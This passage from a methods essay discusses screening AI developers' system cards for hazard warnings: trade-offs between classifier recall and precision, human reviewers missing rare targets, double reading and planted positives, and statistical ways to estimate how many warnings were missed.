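| GPT-4.1 nano | Highest recall without including everything | 505 | 7,598 | 1.9% |
| Ministral 8B | Perfect recall | 515 | 9,180 | 0% |

Choosing the model by weighted MCC instead of accuracy cut the share of lost papers from 63.3% to 5.8%. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do much better, but the measures would differ in the same way in how they rank any models with such different error patterns. MCC and weighted MCC ranked different models first in 12 of the 22 reviews that allowed a comparison.

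The same table shows the danger of looking only at recall. GPT-4.1 nano finds 20 more papers than GPT-4o but raises 5,855 more false alarms, or 293 for each extra paper. It is never the best choice, however the two errors are weighted. GPT-4o is better if missing a paper is less than about 248 times as bad as a false alarm, and above that ratio it is better for reviewers to read all 9,695 papers.

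The default weight of ten has weak support. Madeyski and colleagues say they have no independent rationale for it. In the 12 reviews where the two measures disagreed, the preferred model changed at weights between 1.1 and 6.4, with a median of about 2.7, so they argue that ten is a conservative default. But this shows only that they would choose the same model in each of these reviews at a weight of seven as at ten, not that losing a paper is ten times as bad as reading an irrelevant one. Other researchers have used very different weights, including 30.

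The weight in weighted MCC also doesn't work exactly as a cost ratio. In one of their examples, a stricter threshold produced two more misses and 18 fewer false alarms than a looser one. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the stricter threshold's errors cost slightly more (177 against 175), yet its weighted MCC was much higher (0.330 against 0.195). On the 20,000 passages, B's weighted MCC overtakes A's at a weight of about 16, but B's total cost falls below A's only when the cost ratio passes 25. At the default weight of ten, A scores higher even though it misses 40% of the warnings. A team that has estimated a cost ratio would do better to add up the costs directly, as Ferrer also recommends.

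Their survey of 29 papers on screening with language models suggests that few researchers do this. Seventeen of the papers reported accuracy, and only seven gave the four counts needed to calculate other measures. Five claimed to save reviewers work, but none reduced its estimate of the saving to account for relevant papers missed.

### The case for recall first

The main argument for putting recall first is that human review can remove false alarms, raising the precision of the final list to nearly 100%, but can't recover passages that score below the threshold. A reader who opens a flagged passage and finds a routine description of monitoring loses perhaps half a minute. If the classifier misses a sentence saying that a filter never ran, nobody is likely to look at it.

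When warnings are rare, low precision also adds less work than it seems to. Nine in ten of B's flags are wrong, but a team that uses B still avoids reading 95% of the text. At half a minute per passage, reading the 920 additional passages takes under eight hours, or about 13 minutes for each of the 35 extra warnings. That is little time for a regulator who might discover that a safeguard against biological weapons had been off for months. A developer's compliance team or a newspaper's investigations desk would probably agree.

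This argument depends on the costs, though, and a team that puts recall first as a principle can easily go too far.

### Objections to putting recall first

Flagging every passage gives perfect recall, so a team that cared only about recall wouldn't need a classifier. A sensible team that puts recall first lowers the threshold only until marginal precision is too low to justify more reading. Going from B to all 20,000 passages would find five more warnings, each taking about 3,800 passages, or 32 hours, of reading. Few people willing to spend 13 minutes of reading to find a warning would also spend 32 hours. The team still has to decide where to stop between those figures.

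A more serious objection is that the costs are guesses, since nobody can say how much harm it does to society when an analyst overlooks a hedged warning. But the team only needs to know which range of ratios leads to each setting, not an exact figure. An analyst can start by estimating how long they would be willing to read to find one more warning. At half a minute per passage, 30 minutes is 60 passages, which leads to the setting that flags 500. Two hours is 240 passages, which leads to B. Any answer between about 14 minutes and an hour leads to the same setting as 30 minutes, so a rough guess is good enough.

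If the plausible range of cost ratios covers several settings, Flores and colleagues propose averaging the cost over that range. They start from the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the scores and the true labels. It is equivalent to the average cost of the errors over every possible ratio. Half of that average comes from ratios at which a false alarm is worse than a miss, which makes no sense when searching for warnings. Their bounded version leaves those ratios out. It also assumes that the scores are good enough to use as probabilities, which they may not be with ten warnings to train on.

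Some warnings matter more than others, and a passage on a failed weapons safeguard matters more than one on a test that ended an hour early. Madeyski and colleagues raise the same problem with research papers of unequal quality. The cost-based rule can account for this if each passage has its own value $L_i$, so that the team reads it when $p_iL_i>r$. Suppose a failed weapons safeguard is worth 200 readings and a minor limitation is worth five. The team should read a passage with a 2% chance of reporting the failed safeguard, which is worth four readings, and skip one with a 10% chance of reporting the minor limitation, which is worth half a reading. Elkan gives a similar example from banking, where the loss from approving a fraudulent payment depends on the payment's size.

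People usually have to read a warning to learn how serious it is, so a workable compromise is to set a lower threshold for passages on a few subjects, such as weapons or loss of control. This favours the hazards people already worry about, so it shouldn't replace a general search.

How much a missed warning matters should depend on whether the reader would learn of the hazard some other way. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 covers the sandbox incident twice, so a reader would lose little if a classifier missed the half-sentence in the summary. If all of a collection's missed passages were repeats, 60% recall could be good enough. But developers tend to repeat the incidents they treat as important, while a hedged remark about the limits of a test may appear only once. Those remarks are also the hardest for a classifier to find, so the warnings it misses are probably repeated less often than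 the ones it flags, which strengthens the case for high recall.

Finally, some uses need precision from the start, such as comparing developers by counting flags, where B's total is ten times too high. In principle a researcher can correct the count by subtracting the expected false alarms. If $f$ is the share of passages flagged, $R$ the recall and $a$ the share of negatives flagged, the estimated prevalence is

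$$\hat\pi=\frac{f-a}{R-a}$$

With B's true rates, this gives the correct 0.5%. But if the researcher had estimated $a$ as 4.0% instead of 4.55%, it would give 1.1%, or 220 warnings instead of 100. B is a poor tool for counting unless people check its flags, so the objection holds for fully automatic counts.

A public accusation needs precision even more, because wrongly accusing a company of hiding a hazard can damage both the company and the accuser's credibility. However, reading a passage and publishing an accusation are separate decisions, and each can have its own threshold. Ferrer makes a similar point about medicine, where a doctor who sees a scan can operate, send the patient home or order more tests. If a false accusation is 20 times as bad as failing to publish a true one, the same formula gives a publication threshold of 20/21, or about 95%. A journalist can use a 1% threshold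 for what to read and a 95% threshold for what to print. The objection therefore applies to publishing a classifier's output unread, which would be a bad idea at any realistic precision.

### Valuing a passage by whether it could change a decision

The reasoning above assumes that each warning is valuable in itself, but people often search documents to answer a question, and further warnings add nothing once they have the answer. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) presents a method based on this idea, in which a reader goes down a ranked list, decides after each document whether to continue, and finally chooses between two actions.

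Suppose an analyst has to decide whether to open an inquiry into a failed safeguard. Let $b$ be the analyst's current probability that the failure occurred. Let $V_1$ be the difference in value between the right and the wrong decision if it did occur, and $V_0$ the same difference if it didn't. An analyst who opens no inquiry expects to lose $bV_1$ through error, and one who opens an inquiry expects to lose $(1-b)V_0$. The better action is the one with the smaller loss, so the analyst should open an inquiry if

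$$b>\frac{V_0}{V_0+V_1}$$

This is the cost-based threshold again, applied to the decision instead of to a passage. The smaller of the two losses is also the most that any further information could be worth, because certainty would remove it. Economists call this the expected value of perfect information:

$$EVPI=\min\big(bV_1,\ (1-b)V_0\big)$$

Fletcher and Stevenson multiply it by $\rho$, the probability that the next document contains relevant evidence, and continue reading as long as

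$$\rho\cdot EVPI>r$$

In this invented example of the rule, the unit of value is the effort of reading one passage, so $r=1$. The analyst starts at $b=0.5$, both stakes are worth 500 readings, and one clear passage would prove that the safeguard failed. If it did fail, each passage has a chance $q$ of proving it, so $\rho=bq$. Each passage that proves nothing lowers $b$ a little.

| Next passage | $q$ | $b$ before reading | $\rho$ | EVPI | $\rho\cdot EVPI$ | Decision |
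|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 15% | 250 | 37.5 | Read |
| 2 | 20% | 41% | 8.2% | 206 | 17.0 | Read |
| 3 | 10% | 36% | 3.6% | 179 | 6.4 | Read |
| 4 | 5% | 34% | 1.7% | 168 | 2.8 | Read |
| 5 | 1% | 32% | 0.3% | 162 | 0.5 | Stop |

If the first four passages prove nothing, the analyst stops and opens no inquiry, even though there is still a 32% chance that the safeguard failed. If the first passage proves the failure, the analyst stops there and opens an inquiry.

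The rule stops too early in this case. A document that can settle the question by itself can be worth more than $\rho\cdot EVPI$, which Fletcher and Stevenson describe as an upper limit on the next document's worth. The fifth passage has a 0.32% chance of proving the failure, and proof would save the analyst from a mistake as bad as 500 wasted readings, so the passage is worth about 1.6 readings and the analyst should read it. The formula gives only 0.5 because it counts the probability of a failure twice, once in $\rho$ and once in EVPI. For warnings, where the evidence may be both unlikely and decisive, multiplying $\rho$ by $V_1$ would be better whenever the analyst would otherwise open no inquiry.

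Despite this, the rule did well in their experiments. The first was on patents, where one earlier document describing the same invention is enough to reject an application. It used 1,000 test cases, half with such documents and half without, and set the combined stakes equal to the cost of reading 1,000 documents. The second was on medical reviews of whether a diagnostic test is accurate enough to adopt, where evidence accumulates from study to study. It set the stakes equal to the cost of reading 10,000 documents. Net utility is the value of the decisions minus the cost of reading.

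| Task and stopping rule | Documents read | Relevant documents found | Correct decisions | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents: value of information | 3.4 | 7.9% | 89.1% | 0.225 |
| Patents: fixed number | 100 | 27.3% | 95.8% | 0.142 |
| Patents: recall target | 2,148 | 28.7% | 100% | −1.898 |
| Medical reviews: value of information, in batches | 465 | 38.0% | 94.1% | 0.223 |
| Medical reviews: fixed number | 184 | 47.8% | 86.8% | 0.210 |
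| Medical reviews: learned rule that rewards recall | 6,012 | 100% | 100% | −0.312 |

These results are for a decision threshold of 80%, which means that acting on nonexistent evidence is four times as bad as overlooking real evidence. With a threshold of 20% on the medical reviews, simply reading 100 documents had the highest net utility (0.236, against 0.196 for the batch method), although it led to fewer correct decisions.

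At the 80% threshold, 89% of decisions were correct even though only 8% of the relevant documents were found. This is a weaker argument against high recall than it looks. The reader approves every application unless a document proves it invalid, so all 109 errors were approvals of invalid applications. That is 22% of the 500 invalid applications, which someone checking whether safeguards had failed would probably consider a poor result.

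Fletcher and Stevenson also tested a threshold of 20% on the patents, which makes overlooking evidence four times as bad as acting on evidence that doesn't exist. At this threshold, the rule required reading 5.5 documents on average, and 83.1% of its decisions were correct. The reported net utility implies that the rule missed only about 3% of the invalid applications but wrongly rejected about 31% of the valid ones. When misses are much worse than false alarms, the best policy again has high recall and many false alarms, though here the errors are counted per decision instead of per passage.

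The right unit depends on the question. A reporter checking whether a company has ever admitted that a certain safeguard failed can stop at the first clear admission. If none turns up, the reporter needs high recall before writing that the company never admitted it. For a regulator compiling a list of every disclosed hazard, the right basis for the threshold is the harm from each missed passage.

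## Reviewing what the classifier flags

A regulator who wants a list of every disclosed hazard will usually work in two stages. First, a classifier flags anything that might be a warning. Then people, or a slower and more careful model, apply the codebook strictly to the flagged passages. The second stage can't recover a warning that the first one missed, so the first stage needs the higher recall.

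Skimming a passage may take half a minute, but a reviewer who also checks the surrounding paragraph, applies the codebook and records a decision needs longer. At two minutes each, classifier B's 1,000 flags take about 33 hours to review, most of a working week. That is 31 hours more than classifier A's 80 flags take, for 35 more warnings, or 53 minutes per additional warning. Two minutes is a cautious estimate. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) reports that one experienced reviewer took 1.04 minutes per paper to screen research papers by title and abstract, and a team of student assistants took 1.44.

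Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise 90% of the true warnings in the flagged pile, the final recall is

$$0.95\times 0.90=0.855$$

Of 100 warnings, the classifier misses five and the reviewers miss nine or ten more. If the reviewers also wrongly accept 2% of the 905 false alarms, the final list has about 18 wrong entries and a precision of 83%. A team that reports the classifier's 95% as the recall of the whole process leaves out the warnings the reviewers miss, which outnumber those the classifier misses.

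### People miss rare targets

The 90% may depend on how many false alarms the reviewers have to read. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Wolfe and colleagues found that the miss rate in an artificial baggage-screening task rose fourfold when they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. It also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity is unlikely to be the only cause in real workplaces.

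When targets are rare, people are more likely to overlook atypical members of a category than obvious ones, according to *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search*. A reviewer of system cards would therefore be more likely to miss warnings that are hedged and only half a sentence long. The same paper tested whether threatening targets such as snakes are protected from the effect of rarity, and found no evidence that people prioritize them. Boredom may be part of the problem. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared 60 people's searches at 10% and 50% prevalence and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

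The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that helped was adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and participants learned whether they had been right, but this also raised false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews later attempts. Showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at made no difference. Asking them which item most resembled the target eliminated the effect, but the effect returned when other researchers added a yes-or-no decision about the chosen item, which is the kind of decision a reviewer of flagged passages has to make.

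These experiments used letters and pictures, so a team can't use them to estimate how many written warnings its reviewers will miss. Some features do carry over. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on, unlike the brief signals in older studies of vigilance, and the same is true of a passage. But in one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, people missed 32% of rare letters, and eye tracking showed that in more than half of those misses they had never looked at the letter. A reviewer who sees one passage at a time will almost certainly look at it, although they may skip a clause. Their errors are closer to the remaining misses, in which people looked straight at the target and didn't recognise it.

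Classifier B's flagged pile is 9.5% warnings, close to the 10% in many of these experiments. That is much better than the 0.5% in the whole collection, but A's pile is 75% warnings. If lower precision makes reviewers less attentive, flagging more passages can reduce the number of warnings they find. Suppose reviewers recognise 82 of the 91 warnings (90%) in B's top 500 passages. The next 500 passages contain only four more warnings. If reading all 1,000 lowered the reviewers' recognition rate to 86%, they would do twice the work and still find only 82 warnings.

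### An audit of hazard screening

*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, provides evidence from people reading text at work. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for vehicle defects mainly by reading drivers' complaints. One employee read all of the nearly 78,000 complaints it received in 2014, about 330 each working day, and passed roughly 10% to eight advanced screeners. This employee spent half the day on other duties and decided on each complaint within seconds. At two minutes each, a day's complaints would have taken 11 hours.

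The agency had no formal guidance for this first screening, and the division chief described his oversight of it as "minimal". The auditors warned that the process had a single point of failure, because there was no guarantee that anyone would look at the other 90% again. In the advanced screening, screeners were supposed to record why they rejected a complaint, but in the last quarter of 2013 they gave no justification for about 57% of rejections. Four of the eight screeners told the auditors that they didn't consistently search all complaints for similar problems, in some cases because it took too long.

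The audit applies to system cards more directly than the letter experiments do, because NHTSA's staff were reading prose for signs of danger. It gives no miss rate, since the auditors didn't recheck a sample of the rejected complaints. They blamed poor training, weak supervision and missing guidance, but didn't examine whether rarity played a part. The clearest lesson is that a high-recall classifier must not flag more than reviewers have time to read carefully, or they will speed up until they filter almost as crudely as the software.

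### When both readers make the same mistake

A second reader does not always help. In 2007, two NHTSA employees reviewed the file on a fatal crash in which a Chevrolet Cobalt's airbags had failed to deploy. Neither noted that a state trooper's report in the file named the ignition switch as a possible cause. One recorded that the car's power had been in the "accessory" position, a key sign of the defect, but attributed the failure to the long delay between the first and final impacts. Officials told the auditors that the office had been uncertain at the time about when the airbags were supposed to deploy. General Motors began recalling the cars seven years later, and the auditors cite more than 110 deaths linked to the switch.

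With classifier B, the first reviewer misses an average of 9.5 of the 95 flagged warnings. If a second reviewer rereads everything the first one rejected and makes independent mistakes, they recover 90% of the missed warnings on average, and final recall rises from 85.5% to 94%. But if the codebook says that mitigations never count, and all the missed warnings are mitigations that reveal an earlier gap, both reviewers reject the same passages and the second recovers nothing in 30 more hours of reading.

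Blind spots that the classifier and the reviewer share are harder to notice. If B's five misses are among the ten warnings that the reviewer would also have missed, the reviewer misses only the other five and recognises 90 of the 95 flagged warnings. Final recall is then 90%, which is better than 85.5%. But a check of the flagged passages would overstate the reviewer's reliability, because it leaves out the hardest warnings. Having the same reviewer read the unflagged passages wouldn't recover those five.

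Figalová and colleagues measured how much readers' mistakes overlap. They had 1,131 papers screened for a review of how people interpret one another's gaze, a topic that takes judgement to recognise. One reviewer read all the papers, four assistants divided the same papers among themselves, and language models screened the full set seven times. The researchers then read the full text of nearly every paper kept by any of four screenings chosen in advance, and found 316 that belonged in the review.

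| Screening | Papers kept | Share of the 316 found |
|---|---|---|
| Single reviewer | 42.2% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4, about 100 papers per file | 43.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4, all papers at once | 34.6% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 100 per file | 56.7% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3 Thinking, about 100 per file | 63.1% | 77.2% |
| Single reviewer or the assistants | 57.2% | 98.1% |
| Single reviewer or GPT-5.4 | 57.3% | 97.2% |
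| Either of two identical GPT-5.4 runs | 48.5% | 87.3% |

The assistants missed only six of the 54 papers that the single reviewer had missed. The repeat run of GPT-5.4 missed 40 of the 55 papers that its first run had missed, compared with about nine if the errors had been independent. The two runs disagreed on 94 papers, but their errors overlapped too much for a repeat run to be a good substitute for a different reader. A person combined with GPT-5.4 did almost as well as two human screenings and kept practically the same number of papers.

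The 98.1% figure is probably too high. Both human screenings helped determine which papers got a full reading, and a paper that all four preselected screenings rejected could not be among the 316. A later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 of those rejected papers, and when the researchers looked at them again, they thought two should have had a full reading.

The table is also evidence against treating low precision as a sign of high recall. Gemini 3 Thinking's screening kept more papers than any other single screening, but it found fewer relevant ones than the reviewer who kept a third fewer papers overall.

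### Language models in both stages

A language model can do both the first pass and the strict reading. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used this design to study how research on AI safety and AI ethics treats racial harm. A cheap model, prompted to keep a paper when unsure, first sorted 69,290 conference papers by title and abstract and kept 8,374 (12.1%). A related model then read these with a prompt of about 4,100 words and confirmed 6,408. Together, the two stages cost about 81% less than using the long prompt on every paper.

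The confirmation stage accepted 77% of what the first pass had kept, so the first pass was much more precise than classifier B. Perhaps abstracts state their subject clearly, or the prompt was less permissive in practice than it sounds. To check the first pass, Silva and Oduro ran a model from another company on 400 of the papers, and one of the two authors settled the models' 30 disagreements about which papers to keep. The original model was wrong in 18, each time by keeping a paper it should have dropped. This suggests the instruction worked as intended, but it doesn't establish recall, because the sample included only 200 of the roughly 61,000 dropped papers and nobody checked the ones both models had rejected.

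The detailed reading made a different kind of error when recording whether abstracts named Black communities. In all four disagreements where the human reviewer found the original model wrong, the model had missed a paper. Some abstracts only implied the group, for example by mentioning "dark-skinned patients". A strict reading of system cards could miss implied warnings in the same way.

Prompts that don't favour recall can miss many more relevant papers. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) tested models on 34,528 papers from 24 reviews, the collection Madeyski and colleagues had reanalysed. Nine models missed between 34% and 58% of the relevant papers. On a sample of 1,726 papers, eight newer models missed 59% on average, and seven older ones missed 49%. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best MCC, at 0.46, but missed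 62% of the relevant papers. The much older GPT-4o missed 36%, with an MCC of 0.44.

The newer models were stricter, with an average precision of 64% against 58% for the older ones. Stronger models have come out since, and prompting a model to include doubtful cases might reverse the pattern. Still, a team that replaces its first-pass model with a better one should measure recall again, because a model with better overall scores can miss more warnings.

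Huotala and colleagues also had the newer models judge each inclusion rule separately, then computed the overall decision from the answers. Average recall fell from 41% to 38%, and precision fell slightly too. With many rules, one wrong answer is enough to exclude a relevant paper. A reviewer with a checklist could miss true warnings in the same way. If a passage must pass three tests and the reviewer fails a true warning on each test 5% of the time, only about 86% of true warnings pass all three. It is safer to treat a single failed test as a reason for a second look.

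### Making better use of the reading time

Ranking passages by score lets reviewers start with the ones most likely to be warnings, which a yes-or-no flag doesn't distinguish from the other flagged passages. The table applies the 90% recognition rate to the ranking behind classifiers A and B.

| Passages read, from the top | Reading time | Warnings among them | Warnings recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
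| 80 | 2.7 hours | 60 | 54 |
| 200 | 6.7 hours | 80 | 72 |
| 500 | 16.7 hours | 91 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 33.3 hours | 95 | 86 |

Reviewers who run out of time after 200 passages will have found 72 warnings. If they had read B's pile in random order, they would have found about 17. Huotala and colleagues cite a study in which a language model ranked research on animal-borne diseases, which saved at least 70% of the screening work at 95% recall.

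Ranking makes it harder for reviewers to stay attentive, though. Only 0.8% of the last 500 passages are warnings, a slightly lower share than in the hardest version of the baggage task, and reviewers reach these passages last, knowing they have already read the best candidates. If the team will read all 1,000 anyway, it could read the top 80 first and the rest in random order.

With a fixed budget, a team also has to choose between reading more passages and reading the top-ranked ones twice. In 33 hours, it can read 1,000 passages once and find about 86 warnings, or have two people read the top 500. If their errors are independent, the two readers find 90 of the 91 warnings in those 500. Reading twice is the better choice as long as the second reader misses no more than about 60% of the warnings that the first one missed. In Figalová and colleagues' experiment, this overlap in misses was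 11% between the single reviewer and the assistants and 73% between the two GPT-5.4 runs. The human figure is optimistic, but it is far below 60%. A second person therefore looks like a better use of the time than a lower threshold, but a second run of the same model does not.

Grouping duplicates saves time without excluding any subject. Developers reuse sentences from one card to the next, and many of those sentences will be false alarms every time. If 300 of B's flags are 100 passages that each appear three times, reading one copy of each saves nearly seven hours. But a reviewer who mistakes a warning for a false alarm then discards every copy of it, whereas reading the three copies separately would give three chances to notice it.

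Small differences between copies can also matter, as when Google DeepMind dropped "2x" from its threshold, so software should show reviewers the words that changed. Skipping a document because it looks like a copy is the same shortcut NHTSA's first screener took when he set aside complaints that he believed an existing recall already covered. This shortcut is risky when the decision takes seconds.

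Planted positives are known warnings that the team mixes into the text under review without telling the reviewers which ones they are. Airports similarly project images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Becker and colleagues tested the idea with students who searched for letters. They added 50 displays that always contained a target and told the students afterwards where it was. In the eye-tracking experiment, this raised detection of the real, rare targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came less from the feedback than from making targets seem more common.

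The benefit didn't extend to other targets. When students searched for both T and O but every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding O. A team that plants only sandbox escapes may therefore train its reviewers to look only for sandbox escapes. The planted passages should include hedged remarks, admissions about weak tests and mitigations that reveal a gap, with product names and dates changed so that reviewers can't recognise an old card.

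Planting warnings takes much less work than adding a second reader. Fifty extra passages take under two hours, and they raise the share of warnings in B's pile from 9.5% to nearly 14%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, so a team that can use two independent readers shouldn't replace one of them with planted warnings.

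Plants also measure the reviewers' recognition rate, which the final recall of 85.5% depends on. If reviewers catch 45 of the 50 plants, their true rate on passages like these is probably between 78% and 97%. With B's recall of 95%, the final recall would then be between 74% and 92%, provided the plants are as hard to recognise as the real warnings.

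## Estimating how many warnings were missed

The example assumes that classifier B finds 95 of 100 warnings. A real team has to estimate recall. Usually, people label the warnings in a random test set without seeing the classifier's output, and the team then counts how many of those warnings the classifier flagged.

Suppose the test set contains 20 warnings and the classifier flagged 19. Measured recall is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 99.9%. Its lower end is the recall $p$ at which a classifier would have only a 2.5% chance of finding 19 or more of the 20:

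$$20p^{19}(1-p)+p^{20}=0.025\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx 0.751$$

The upper end of the confidence interval is the recall $p$ at which the classifier would have a 2.5% chance of missing at least one of the 20 warnings, so $1-p^{20}=0.025$ and $p\approx 0.999$. The result is therefore consistent with the classifier missing anywhere from almost none to a quarter of all warnings.

With 190 found out of 200, the interval narrows to between 91% and 98%. But at a prevalence of 0.5%, a random test set needs about 4,000 passages to include 20 warnings and 40,000 to include 200, which is twice the whole collection. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of how vendors promote software for searching legal documents, objects to the common claim that a sample of 385 documents has a "margin of error of ±5%". That margin doesn't apply to recall, which depends only on the relevant documents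 in the sample. In this collection, 385 random passages would contain about two warnings.

### Sampling the unflagged remainder

A team that reads all of B's flagged passages already knows about the 95 warnings there, assuming it recognises them all. The only unknown is how many warnings are in the 19,000 unflagged passages, so further labelling helps most there.

Suppose the team reads 1,000 of them at random and finds no warnings. If a share $p$ of the unflagged remainder were warnings, the chance of such a clean sample would be about $(1-p)^{1000}$. The largest $p$ that leaves at least a 5% chance is the upper limit at 95% confidence. For a sample of $n$,

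$$(1-p)^n=0.05\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Here it gives 0.3%, and 0.3% of 19,000 is 57 warnings. Recall could therefore be as low as 95/(95 + 57), or about 62%.

To show that recall is at least 90%, the team has to show that B missed few enough warnings:

$$\frac{95}{95+m}\ge 0.9\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\le 10.56$$

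By the rule of three, this takes $19{,}000\times 3/10.56$, or about 5,400 clean readings. The rule slightly exaggerates the work, because it treats the remainder as endless. A team that has read thousands of passages has ruled out a good part of the remainder directly. If B had missed $m$ warnings among $N_0$ unflagged passages, the chance that a sample of $n$ contained none of them would be at most $(1-n/N_0)^m$. The team needs this to be no more than 5% for $m=11$, the smallest number that would put recall below 90%:

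$$n=N_0\left(1-0.05^{1/m}\right)=19{,}000\left(1-0.05^{1/11}\right)\approx 4{,}530$$

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) derives this formula. It gives the sample size only for the case in which the sample contains no warnings. B has missed five warnings, so the sample may well contain one.

| Recall to be shown | Clean readings needed | Chance of a clean sample if B missed five |
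|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,339 | 69% |
| 80% | 2,230 | 54% |
| 90% | 4,530 | 26% |
| 95% | 7,468 | 8% |

B's recall is well above 90%, but a team that reads a sample of 4,530 passages will probably find a missed warning and so fail to show that recall is above 90%. A larger sample can allow for a few missed warnings, but the team would need to read about 65% of the remainder to have a better than 80% chance of showing this.

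Cleverer sampling can't remove this burden. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a lower limit that applies even if the team chooses each passage based on the labels so far. For B and a 90% target, an audit that always succeeds when nothing is missing must read at least about 1,640 unflagged passages on average. This number is high because warnings are rare. In their own example, a classifier flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences, and a fifth of the flagged sentences in a sample are relevant. Reading 500 flagged sentences and 300 unflagged ones is enough to show a recall of 85% if none of the 300 is relevant.

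Single estimates from small samples can also be very misleading. If the team reads 1,000 unflagged passages and finds no warning, it estimates recall at 100%. If it finds one, that warning counts as 19 missed warnings, and the estimate falls to 83%. No result could produce the correct figure of 95%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example from document search in which true recall is 25% but the estimates average 31%. Webber also points out that people who evaluate their own system have an incentive to keep the sample small, because a small sample is less likely to contain anything the system missed. Reporting a lower limit on recall removes that incentive, because a smaller sample lowers the limit.

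### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Missed warnings are more likely to have scores just below the threshold than scores near zero. The team can therefore stratify the remainder by score and read a larger share of the passages near the threshold. As with the keyword tiers, it then has to weight the results. If stratum $s$ has $N_s$ passages, and the team reads $n_s$ of them and finds $k_s$ warnings, the estimated number of missed warnings is

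$$\hat M=\sum_s N_s\,\frac{k_s}{n_s}$$

Suppose the team reads 1,000 of the 2,000 highest-scoring unflagged passages and finds two warnings, then reads 500 of the other 17,000 and finds none. The weighted estimate is $2{,}000\times 2/1{,}000+0=4$ missed warnings, for a recall of 96%. Without weights, two warnings in 1,500 passages would give an estimate of about 25 in all 19,000 unflagged passages, and a recall of 79%. The unweighted recall is too low because the calculation treats passages near the threshold as typical of the rest.

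*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends this method for estimating how much rule-breaking content online platforms miss. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people still decide the labels. The paper also advises spending few labels on strata where violations are very rare, which can be risky for a team that wants a guarantee about recall. By the rule of three, finding no warnings in 500 readings from the lower stratum is consistent with about 100 missed warnings there, so recall could be below 50% despite the estimate of 96%. Any warnings of a kind the classifier never learned to recognise would be in that stratum.

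### Test sets and labels that distort recall

Some teams measure recall only on passages that the classifier or a keyword search has already selected. If the test set contains only passages the classifier flagged, measured recall is 100% by construction. The unflagged passages could still contain anywhere from zero to 19,000 warnings, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no analysis of the flagged passages' labels can narrow that range without further assumptions.

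Test sets built from keyword matches cause a less obvious version of the same problem. Suppose 60 of the 100 warnings contain one of the team's keywords. Classifier A, which finds 60 warnings in all, might find 54 of the warnings with keywords and only six of the other 40. Its recall would be 90% on the keyword matches and 60% on the whole collection.

A sample also stops being a fair test of recall once the team has used it to improve the classifier. If the team finds two missed warnings and lowers the threshold until the classifier flags both, the classifier will have perfect recall on that sample. The team therefore needs a fresh sample each time it revises the classifier or threshold.

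If a coder wrongly marks one of 1,000 unflagged passages as a warning, the estimated number of misses rises by 19. A second person can quickly check every positive in the sample, since there will be only a few. Warnings that the coders overlook are harder to correct for. If coders recognise at least a share $s$ of every kind of warning, the team can divide the upper limit on misses by $s$. If they find no warnings in the 1,000 passages and $s=0.9$, the limit rises from 57 to 63, and the lowest plausible recall falls to 60%. If they recognise only half the warnings, the lowest plausible recall falls to 45%.

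A value of one half for $s$ may be plausible, because readers tend to miss rare targets and only one in 3,800 of B's unflagged passages is a warning. Planting known warnings among the passages can help measure $s$.

### When to stop reading a ranked list

A team that reads passages in order of score, without a fixed threshold, needs to know when it has found enough of the warnings. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) turns the sampling calculation into a stopping rule.

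1. The team chooses a target recall $\tau$ and a confidence level, for example 95% for both.
2. It reads from the top of the list until it seems to have found most of the warnings. Call the number found so far $a$.
3. It reads the remaining $N$ passages in random order. After $n$ of them, it has found $k$ more warnings.
4. It calculates $K$, the smallest number of warnings in those $N$ passages that would mean recall is still below the target:

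$$K=\left\lfloor\frac{a+k}{\tau}-a\right\rfloor+1$$

5. It calculates the chance of finding $k$ or fewer warnings in $n$ random readings if there were $K$ to find:

$$P=\sum_{j=0}^{k}\frac{\binom{K}{j}\binom{N-K}{n-j}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

6. It stops if $P$ is below 5%. Otherwise it reads more passages and repeats steps 4 and 5.

For B's ranking and a 90% target, $a=95$ and $K=11$, so the team stops after reading about 4,500 documents without finding a warning, as in the earlier calculation. If it finds one warning before then, $K$ rises to 12 and the stopping point moves to about 6,400 documents.

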